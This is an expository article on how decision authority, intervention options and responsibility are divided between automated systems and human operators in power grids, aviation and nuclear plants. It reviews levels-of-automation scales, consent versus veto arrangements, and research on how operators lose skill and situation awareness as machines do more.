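# How authority and responsibility are divided between automated systems and their human operators

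## What is supervisory control, and what is there to divide?

In supervisory control, a computer controls a process while a person, the operator, monitors it, sets its goals and intervenes when necessary. Power grids, nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft on autopilot and factory robots all run more or less this way. The computer makes most of the adjustments, many of them faster than anyone could follow, and the operator sees and acts on the process through the computer. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the judging, choosing and stopping the computer does, how much the operator does, and who is responsible for the result. Psychologists and engineers have argued about this since around 1950, when it came up in air traffic control.

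The term "supervisory control" owes much to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to a boss working with staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes its own control loop by measuring the process, acting on it and measuring again. In the broader sense, the computer need only condense data into a display or expand a command into detailed actions, without closing a loop. The two may look the same to the operator, but the difference affects authority, because a computer that closes the loop can respond to new information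 with only a blanket authorisation from the operator.

The operator cycles through five roles: planning what the process should do, instructing the computer accordingly (Sheridan also speaks of teaching it), monitoring the execution, intervening where the automatic control falls short, and learning from what happened to plan better next time. While monitoring, the operator makes small corrections from moment to moment. After intervening, the operator instructs the computer again. Lessons affect planning only after a long time.

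A person need not fill all of these roles all the time. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards when something went extremely wrong, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators managed milder failures entirely by themselves.

### A grid control room

A transmission system operator (TSO), the company that runs a high-voltage electricity grid, oversees the grid from a control room. Sensors in the substations, where lines meet, measure voltages and power flows, register whether each circuit breaker is open or closed, and send new values every few seconds. When a value crosses a limit, an alarm appears, and a single fault can set off dozens of alarms. Raw measurements have gaps and errors, so software fits them to a network model, a mathematical copy of the lines, transformers and power stations, and calculates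 the most probable state of the whole grid. Simulation tools then use the model to test hypothetical cases, such as a line failing or the wind picking up.

Operators act on the grid mainly by issuing switching orders, which open or close breakers by remote control or through a crew on site, and by telling power stations to produce more or less. Devices called protection relays automatically cut off a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for any operator to take part.

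In this typical layering, one computer deals with the operator, and many simpler controllers below it each handle their own task. As Sheridan and Hennessy point out, the operator cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system, and might not be able to take it all in even with access to all the data. Software selects, combines and displays most of what the operator knows about the grid.

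### Four things that designers can divide

Interpretation therefore comes first. It means judging from the data what is happening, why, and what will follow. This includes working out whether the reading on a line is real or a sensor has failed, and whether the flow rose because of the wind or because a neighbouring company switched something. Software that groups forty alarms under one heading does part of this interpretation before anyone makes a decision.

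Decision authority is the right and the technical power to decide which action the system takes. If the rules allow an operator to refuse an action but the software provides no way to do so, the operator has the right but not the power, and therefore lacks decision authority.

Intervention options are the actions an operator can take on the process or the automation, such as approving, modifying, vetoing, overriding or stopping. They only partly overlap with decision authority. For example, someone with an emergency stop button can end a course of action without having any say in what replaces it.

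Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, and it can be of at least three kinds. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome by an act or an omission. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a post. For example, the operator on shift has to keep the lines within their limits, whoever or whatever caused the trouble. Legal responsibility means having to answer under the law, for instance by paying a fine or damages. Software can have causal responsibility, but role and legal responsibility have to fall on a person or an organisation because software cannot hold a post or pay damages.

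Designers have put most of their effort into deciding which tasks to automate. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, call for three separate descriptions of any automated system: who performs each task, who has the authority to do what, and who is responsible for the outcome. When they reviewed the literature, they found many methods for the first, but general frameworks and hardly any precise techniques for the other two.

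The best known of those frameworks comes from the German human factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his colleagues. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* relates human control of machines to ability, authority and responsibility, among other concepts. Control here means steering a situation the way one wants it to go, which requires perceiving, choosing and acting. Ability means having the skill and resources, including time, to do that. Authority covers what an actor may do and, separately, whether the actor may change who is in control. Responsibility includes both duty beforehand and accountability afterwards.

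Ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use, and whoever exercised more of the control should bear more of the responsibility. The clearest violation is a machine that does the whole job while the operator keeps all the blame. This is a rule of fairness and good design that no experiment establishes. It is demanding because ability includes having enough time to act, so a veto that nobody could use in the seconds available gives the operator only nominal authority.

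Designers sometimes knowingly break the rule. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the car took over in emergencies that left the driver no time to react. The driver kept the right to override the car because liability law and regulation at the time required it, even though drivers were least able to use that right well in such emergencies. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore hold that the usual demand for final human authority is right in some contexts but not in others.

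### Why a comparison of strengths does not settle who decides

An older and simpler approach is to ask whether people or machines do each task better. Its classic source is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists for the American board in charge of developing air navigation. The report's Fitts list compares people with the machines of the day on eleven points.

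| People surpass machines in the ability to | Machines surpass people in the ability to |
|---|---|
| detect small amounts of light or sound | respond quickly to control signals and apply great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceive patterns of light or sound | perform repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvise and use flexible procedures | store information briefly and then erase it completely |
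| store very large amounts of information for long periods and recall the relevant facts at the right time | reason deductively, which includes computation |
| reason inductively | do many different things at once |
| exercise judgement | |

Fitts cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. He was right to do so, because machine learning, which infers general rules from examples, is a form of induction, and the list had given induction to people. But the list has held up quite well as a rough account of what engineers went on to automate, since fast, heavy and repetitive work did go to machines.

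The list of strengths and weaknesses also suits the way engineers think. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that many control engineers see the human as a disturbance in the system, and that their training teaches them to reduce disturbances. They can then read the list as a guide to replacing people with machines. Cummings proposes dividing tasks according to uncertainty. Automation suits a task when the situation is fairly certain and the sensors are reliable, and people should take a larger part as uncertainty grows. This improves on the list, but it still mainly addresses who can perform a task.

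Knowing whether a person or a machine is better at a task does not settle who should decide. One reason is that most decisions combine computation and judgement. Forecasting the load on a power line takes computation, suspecting that the forecast rests on a faulty sensor takes judgement, and choosing a remedy takes both. In January 2009 the captain of an Airbus A320 without engine power chose to land on the Hudson River, while the flight control system, as Cummings recounts, trimmed the aircraft and computed the ideal glide speed. Both did what they were good at, but comparing their flying skills would not have shown which of them should choose where to land.

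Someone must also decide what counts as a good result. A computer may find the cheapest solution faster than any person, but that doesn't settle whether people want the cheapest one. Sheridan and Hennessy thought people were far better than computers at optimising in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not express the criteria in numbers. Better machines only partly close that gap, because someone still has to weigh the risk to a town against money, and skill in calculation doesn't give anyone the authority to make that choice.

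Fitts and his co-authors seem to have sensed the difference. When they considered how to divide decisions among people, in this case pilots and ground controllers, they wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. They did not use a list of strengths. The pilot knows about ice on the wings and the remaining fuel, while the controller knows the traffic over a wide area. They also proposed equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Such equipment can block a decision but cannot make one, a division of authority that a two-column list cannot show.

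Ability limits how authority can be divided, since giving authority to a person or machine that cannot use it is pointless. Often, however, both the operator and the machine could make a decision well enough, and the choice between them then depends on information, time and who will have to answer for the decision.

### One overload under four arrangements

In an invented example, a power line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. It now carries 900, and as the wind rises the flow is growing by 5 megawatts a minute, so the line will reach its limit in 20 minutes. If the flow keeps growing after that, the conductors will heat up and sag, and a relay may disconnect the line, which would shift its load onto neighbouring lines.

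The TSO has two remedies. It can pay one power station to produce less and another to produce more. That takes 12 minutes to have its full effect, so the order has to go out by minute 8. Or it can switch breakers in a substation to send part of the flow by another route. Switching takes two minutes and costs nothing, but it leaves a town dependent on a single line until the wind drops. The operator also knows from a telephone call that a crew is working next to that line, but the software has no record of the call.

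| What the machine does | Who interprets | Who decides | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays data | The operator | The operator | The operator, with either remedy while time remains |
| Proposes a remedy | The machine first; the operator checks | The operator | The operator, who can approve, modify or reject |
| Acts unless vetoed | The machine; the operator too, if he or she looks in time | The machine, unless the operator objects | The operator, by veto before the deadline and by reversal after it |
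| Acts alone | The machine | The machine | The operator, only afterwards and only if the design includes a manual override |

With only a display, the operator sees "900" and has to notice the trend, extrapolate it, find the cause and think of the remedies. This takes time from the eight minutes in which the power stations can still solve the problem. An operator who notices the trend at minute 10 still has full authority but only one remedy left.

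Suppose the software now makes the forecast and proposes the switching, because it is free. The operator gains several minutes, and the job changes from working out what is happening to checking the software's account of it. An operator who remembers the crew rejects the proposal and calls the power stations. One who clicks "approve" without thinking has formally made the decision, but on an interpretation that lacked the decisive fact about the crew. Bouzekri and colleagues place authority mostly with the computer in this kind of system, where the operator's approval puts the machine's own suggestion into effect. That seems too strong, since nothing happens without the approval, but the proposal does settle much of the decision in advance.

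In the veto arrangement, the software announces that it will switch at minute 5 unless the operator objects. Silence counts as consent, whether the operator agrees, is on the telephone or has not seen the message. The deadline matters as much as the veto. An objection at minute 4 leaves four minutes to call the power stations. A deadline of minute 15 would give the operator longer to object, but a last-minute objection would then block the switching too late for that remedy to take full effect.

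When the machine acts alone, it switches at once and records what it did. What the operator can still do depends on whether a message makes the change noticeable and whether a manual override exists. With both, the operator can order the power stations to adjust before minute 8 and reverse the switching once their output has changed. Without an override, the operator can only telephone the crew and tell them to stop work.

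Suppose that the crew damages the town's only line and the lights go out. Bouzekri and colleagues assign responsibility level by level on a ten-step scale of automation. They assign it to the operator when the computer only offers data, and to both when the operator approves a proposal. Under a veto arrangement, they assign it to the computer if the operator stays silent and to the operator if he or she objects. When the computer acts alone, they assign it wholly to the computer. They reached these assignments by analysis, not by studying accidents, and the assignments work best for causal responsibility. An operator who stayed silent was still on duty and had a duty to look. A court cannot fine the software and will turn to the operator, the TSO or the firm that designed the software. Under the matching rule, whether blaming the operator would be fair depends on whether five minutes were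 enough to notice the message, recall the telephone call and see that the two were related.

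## How can decision authority be divided between operator and machine?

Most discussions of decision authority still use terms from a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation. The levels range from a person who gets no help to a computer that ignores the person. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992, and Inagaki reprints that version in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). The table paraphrases the 1992 wording and adds who decides at each level.

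| Level | What the computer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The operator |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | The operator, among those that remain |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The operator |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The operator |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine, unless the operator objects in time |
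| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The machine |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | The machine |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | The machine |

The levels are evenly numbered, but the steps between them differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the operator sees fewer options. At level 5 the machine carries out the action if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, which is the largest transfer of authority on the scale. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, but this still affects what the operator can do, because nobody can reverse an action without knowing about it.

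In the example of the overloaded line, the plain display is at level 1, the proposal with an "approve" button is at level 5, and the veto is at level 6. The machine that acts alone is at level 7 if it always sends a message. Cummings points out that the scale mainly covers who has the final say and gives much less guidance on how a person and a computer might work together.

### Why one number is not enough

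A single level of automation cannot describe a machine that does much of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer picks a level for each stage. The designer judges each choice mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing the state of the process), vigilance and skill, then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do.

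Decision authority can be divided differently between the pilots and each system in the same cockpit. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of other aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. An autopilot connected to the flight computer follows a route that the pilots have entered.

| Stage | TCAS | Autopilot on a programmed route |
|---|---|---|
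| Acquiring information | The machine detects nearby aircraft | The machine measures position, height and speed |
| Analysing it | The machine predicts a collision | The machine calculates, for example, where the descent must begin |
| Choosing an action | The machine suggests one manoeuvre | The pilots choose the route and the altitudes |
| Carrying it out | The pilots fly the manoeuvre | The machine flies the route |

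With TCAS the machine chooses and the pilots act, while with the autopilot the pilots choose and the machine acts. Averaging the four stages would hide this difference by putting both systems somewhere in the middle. The profile also shows what a modification would change. Connecting TCAS to the autopilot would change only the last row, but the pilots would then supervise the manoeuvre instead of carrying it out.

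Inagaki puts the TCAS advisory at level 4, because pilots may disregard it when they are certain that it is wrong. They have five seconds to start the manoeuvre, so there is little time to become certain. He also gives the system level 4 for carrying out the action, because it has no mechanism for moving the aircraft. Level 4 is an awkward fit here, since its wording, "suggests one", describes choosing an action rather than carrying it out. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their ten levels for decisions, and the levels fit other stages less well.

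The stages are still useful, because automation can limit a decision from an earlier stage. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell and warning lights until it has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after reaching the speed at which the crew is committed to taking off. The pilots keep full authority over how to respond to the fire, but the designers have decided when the pilots learn of it. The delay has a good reason, since a bell at that moment could distract the crew from flying.

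Pilots can also keep the decision when the last stage, carrying out the action, is highly automated. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied full thrust to climb away from a mountain but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki believes that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash. The pilots had already decided to climb, so the machine would only have helped carry out their decision.

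### What happens if the operator says nothing?

Under management by consent, the machine works out an action, displays it and waits for the operator to approve, change or reject it. If the operator does not respond, the machine does not act and the process continues as before. That is fine when waiting is safe, but if a power line is heating up, nobody reduces the load on it.

Under management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless the operator objects. In the version with a time-limited veto, the machine announces the action and starts a countdown, during which the operator can stop it. The operator has to object early enough to leave time for another remedy. A machine at level 7 acts without a countdown, so the operator can object only by undoing what it has done. Closing a breaker again can take minutes, while restarting a large power station may take hours.

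When the operator misses a message, the better default depends on how often the machine's proposals are wrong and how much damage each kind of error does. For a rough calculation, suppose that one proposal in 20 is wrong, that failing to take a right action does one unit of damage, and that taking a wrong one does ten. Under consent, the machine fails to take a right action 19 times in 20, for an average loss of 0.95 units. Under exception, it takes a wrong action one time in 20, for an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. Exception is the better default here, as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times the damage of a missed right one. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, *W* the damage from a wrong action and *M* the damage from a missed right one, exception is better when *p* × *W* is less than (1 − *p*) × *M*.

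If operators miss messages equally often under both arrangements, the miss rate does not affect which arrangement is better, only how much better it is. The calculation leaves out late answers, which favour consent because a machine that is still waiting can act on them. It also assumes that operators who answer judge the proposal correctly.

Management by exception creates a further difficulty when the operator has to recognise the exception without an alert from a machine. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would have more freedom to choose their own paths and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of this system and took them through incidents that might occur in it. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify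 restricting the aircraft, but if they wait for better evidence, they have little time left to solve the problem. A countdown at least shows the operator how long there is to decide, though it provides no more evidence.

### Approving without noticing the problem

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots who have to approve a machine's actions catch the bad ones. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions permitting a change of route, height or speed. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the action or step in.

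Some descents in Olson and Sarter's (1999) *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* involved a goal conflict, in which the clearance contradicts another restriction on the flight or is impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an unexpected way. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure, the display (text or graphics) and whether the equipment could load a clearance from the digital message straight into the flight computer.

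The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the machine proceed. They did worse on implementation conflicts than on goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. On some Boeing aircraft, for example, entering a new landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent, because the designers assumed that a new runway would need a new descent path. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those restrictions, but a pilot who asked only for a different runway has no particular reason to check whether they are still programmed.

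Better access to the data would not have been enough. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page needed to spot one error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. In at least one case, automatic loading made pilots less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot.

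Olson and Sarter attribute the failures partly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do, which left them not knowing what to look for. The automation also gave too little feedback to draw their attention to the unexpected. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both went with poorer detection. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation detect less, even though they have more reason to check it, because they use it less and therefore know less about how it behaves.

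The pilots were professionals working with the type of aircraft they flew, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment cannot show how often pilots approve bad actions in ordinary service, because it put a conflict into every descent. If anything, a run of eight conflicts should have made the pilots more suspicious than usual. Requiring their consent gave them full decision authority, but they often approved actions they would have refused had they understood them. A designer who relies on consent as a safeguard therefore has to show the operator everything the machine is about to change, including changes nobody asked for.

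### Authority that changes hands during operation

In many systems, the division of authority changes during operation. Pilots usually control both steering and height during take-off. They may hand height control to the automation during the climb and steering as well during the cruise, then take one or both back for the descent. Designers could assign the two functions permanently in four ways, but none would be practical. Inagaki calls handing functions back and forth "trading" control, as opposed to "sharing" it, where person and machine work on the same function at the same time. For example, a lane-keeping system shares control when it adds its own force to the driver's steering.

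In adaptive automation, the machine decides when control passes between it and the operator. It may base the decision on an event such as an alarm, on measurements of the operator's workload or performance, or on a model that predicts when the operator will have too much to do. The idea emerged in 1974, during a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that applied artificial intelligence to the cockpit. The engineers found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, who worked on the project, recalled asking why a task should belong strictly to one of them when either could do it acceptably.

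Shifting control between operator and machine during operation counts as adaptive only if the new division is better than the old one by some criterion, such as safety or workload. In Inagaki's example, pilots have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use the opposite end of the runway, which lacks the necessary equipment. They have to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains, under time pressure. This change is not adaptive, because it gives the pilots control just when they could have used more help.

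In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand a task over and when to take it back. The ten levels can also apply to the handover itself, which allows intermediate arrangements. The machine can suggest taking over a task, take it over if the operator approves, or take it over unless the operator objects. A machine that can take over without asking decides how authority is divided. Inagaki notes that this may conflict with the principle that the human must have final authority, but he does not think argument alone can settle the matter. He wants mathematical models, simulations and experiments to show when the machine should decide. The case for letting it do so is strongest in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

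Adaptive automation spares the operator from deciding which tasks to hand over, but it can cause surprises. An operator who has just started dealing with a fault may find that the machine has already taken over that task or handed back another. For a moment, both or neither may be acting on a task. The machine can also misjudge the operator's workload, for instance by treating a pause for thought as a sign of overload. As a result, the operator also has to keep track of who is doing what.

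Adaptable automation is more predictable because the operator orders the changes, but giving the orders takes effort. An operator who is already overloaded has to notice the overload, choose a task to hand over and instruct the machine. The psychologist Earl Wiener found a similar pattern in airline cockpits, which he called "clumsy automation". The automation reduced work during the quiet cruise but added work during the busy departure and arrival, when pilots had to reprogram the computer.

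Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed delegation by "plays" to reduce the work of giving orders. In team sports, a play is a rehearsed plan that the whole team knows by name, so a captain can start a complicated movement with one word. In a control room, the operator would call up a stored plan, set its goal and limits, and leave the details to the machine. For the overloaded line, the operator might select "relieve this line" and add "do not switch anything that leaves the town on one line". The machine would then work out which power stations should change their output. By adding the limit, the operator passes on what they know from the telephone call about the repair crew. The operator could specify more of the plan when there is time, or accept the standard version when in a hurry.

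Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off in how much the operator specifies. Leaving more to the machine reduces the operator's workload but makes the machine's behaviour less predictable. Plays ease this trade-off because a short command carries a lot of agreed meaning, but they cannot remove it. Somebody has to write the plays in advance, operators have to learn exactly what each one includes, and an unforeseen fault may not match any of them. An operator who misremembers a play could also find the machine doing more than expected, as Olson and Sarter's pilots did.

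### Do levels help designers?

Researchers disagree about whether any of these scales help people design systems. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the question. It opened with an article by David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation for years. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. He still wanted to keep the levels and describe them in finer detail, with better data on how people respond to each.

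After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that levels of automation had failed to predict how operators perform in such work. They mainly criticized an analysis that linked the degree of automation (how much of the task the machine does, over all stages) to performance, workload and situation awareness across 18 experiments. Only four of the experiments used participants other than students. In those four, more automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse performance among military personnel in a drone-routing task outside their expertise, and no consistent change on any measure among air traffic controllers. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, situation awareness improved as the automation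 of procedures increased.

Five studies with such different tasks cannot establish that levels have no effect in professional work. Several of the results are scored as zero because the experimenters found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments can easily miss a real one. But the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use levels to predict performance in a nuclear plant, and results from students with a few hours' training do not meet it.

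Practical experience also counts against a simple ladder of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the American aviation authority, in which a working group found that several airlines had written strict levels of automation into their cockpit policies and later dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in many combinations that can't be ranked from low to high. The airlines switched to letting pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Weaker evidence comes from a single 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

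Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels of automation as useful and argued that designers should keep them until they have something better. His critics answered that a poor predictor is not useful in safety-critical design, and that keeping it discourages the search for a replacement. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, again called for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, as a basis for more detailed design frameworks.

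Others took positions in between. Wickens, who co-developed the four stages, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying some parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber but calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and observation in the field. Sheridan, who co-invented the ten levels, was less hopeful. In his commentary, which EE World Online quotes, he doubted that allocating functions could ever become a science and expected design to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

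Much of the disagreement about levels goes away if one separates describing an arrangement from predicting how well it will work. Cummings defended levels in 2014 as a language for engineers to discuss competing designs, and wrote that nobody had intended them as rigid criteria. They are still used for description, as when Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) introduce automation through Parasuraman's types and ten levels. Specifying "level 6 for switching, with a five-minute veto" makes clear that the machine will act unless the operator objects in time, which a phrase like "the operator remains in control" does not. Designers still need trials with real operators and realistic tasks to find out whether five minutes are enough and whether the operator will notice the message.

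Even as a description, the scale assumes one person and one computer, whereas a control room has a crew and many automatic devices. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with each device separately or with a single program that represents them all, and whether the whole crew should be able to follow one member's exchanges with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels. The second question matters because if only one operator sees a proposal and its countdown, a colleague who knows why the proposal is wrong can't object.

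## What happens to operators' ability to step in as machines do more?

An operator can have the right to take over and working controls, yet no longer be able to do it well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate, including stepping in when the automatic control fails. These tasks are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer does the everyday control work that used to prepare people for them.

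### What the operator loses

An experienced operator can bring a process to a higher temperature in a few actions, and the temperature moves smoothly to its new value. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the temperature swinging around the target. The expert's feel for how much to adjust and when fades without practice, so after years of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. This operator has to step in when something is already wrong with the process and the job takes more skill than usual, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

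Finding the fault also takes knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand. Later generations of operators would lack that experience.

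An operator in manual control also keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. Building this picture takes time, and some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. An operator who is called back to an automated process by an alarm does not have that time. In the example of the overloaded power line, the operator had eight minutes to order the power stations to change their output.

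Operators who monitor a system instead of controlling it can miss problems that require them to step in. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some employers make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

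Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator can therefore only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

These losses develop at different speeds. Operators' attention lapses within an hour and their picture of the current situation goes out of date within a shift, while their skill and knowledge probably fade over months or years. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can measure the first two losses but is too short to measure the loss of skill.

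### Takeover in the laboratory

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over from automation by giving them a navigation task with an automated adviser that then failed. Participants who had left more of the decisions to the machine had poorer situation awareness and did worse when they had to continue alone. These problems were smaller with intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decisions, than with full automation.

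Two years earlier, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had studied complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has been working well. Their participants did several flight tasks at once while automation handled one of them. They missed more of its failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. Paying less attention to a reliable machine is sensible most of the time, which makes complacency hard to train away. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without adequate checking.

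Other experiments gave mixed results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments against criticism from Jamieson and Skraaning. In the meta-analysis, they tested whether a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more while the automation works and hurts more when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

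For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated. They also ranked the results, treating them as tied where the experimenters had found no significant difference. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. It ranges from 1, when every step up in automation goes with a higher result, to −1, when every step up goes with a lower one.

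| What the experimenters measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the expected trade-off, but results varied considerably between experiments. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Workload fell in six, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average reduction was too small to be statistically reliable. The gain in normal performance is the best-supported result.

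The losses were largest when automation moved from analysing information, the second of the four stages, to choosing the action, the third. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. It still makes sense that losses would grow at this point, because people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation well enough to choose. If takeover matters, designers should leave the operator at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

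Letting operators choose what to delegate does not seem to be enough. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested this at Idaho National Laboratory with a simulated chemical plant that psychology students could learn to run. They compared manual control, full automation and two arrangements in between. In the intermediate arrangement, the software proposed actions and the participant chose among them. In the adaptable one, the participant chose which of four tasks to delegate.

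More automation improved control in normal running but worsened situation awareness and control after a fault. Adaptable automation did better than the intermediate version in normal running, but it improved neither situation awareness nor the handling of faults, probably because people who have delegated a task stop following it, even if they were free to keep it. An earlier experiment with 101 students had found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate versions.

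Operators who keep a small part of the decision may also do better at their other tasks. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve pilots follow a flight path in a simulator, watch a set of lights and gauges, and attack targets on the ground. In one condition the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired, and in another the computer fired as well. The pilots reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they did the firing themselves, although Hancock had expected full automation to leave them more attention for their other tasks.

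The pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so automatic firing gave them something else to monitor rather than relieving them of the task. The experiment is evidence against the assumption that automating one more step always frees attention, but it does not show how well the pilots would have taken over after a failure.

### Do licensed nuclear operators show the same losses?

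In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the trade-off using their experiment with licensed nuclear operators, in which situation awareness had improved with automation. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator, either manually or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer aid. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures or change their workload.

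Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier studies had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, while operators helped when something failed. The operators had no experience with automation that ran the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track. The researchers searched performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs of this and picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine. They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

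One possible explanation is that licensed operators have years of training, which a few sessions with an automated aid can't undo. That would fit Bainbridge's argument, because the crews would have been using skills they had acquired earlier. It would not show that people who had only ever worked with the aid could do the same.

Crews may also cope better than individuals, such as a student alone at a screen, because one member can notice what another has missed.

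A 2002 experiment in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF counts slightly against both explanations. Automated procedures made participants' normal work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how they handled failures. But the reported statistics imply a dozen or so participants at most, and they were not required to use the automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning write that the participants worked alone and that most were engineers rather than licensed operators, although a summary table in the same presentation lists them as licensed.

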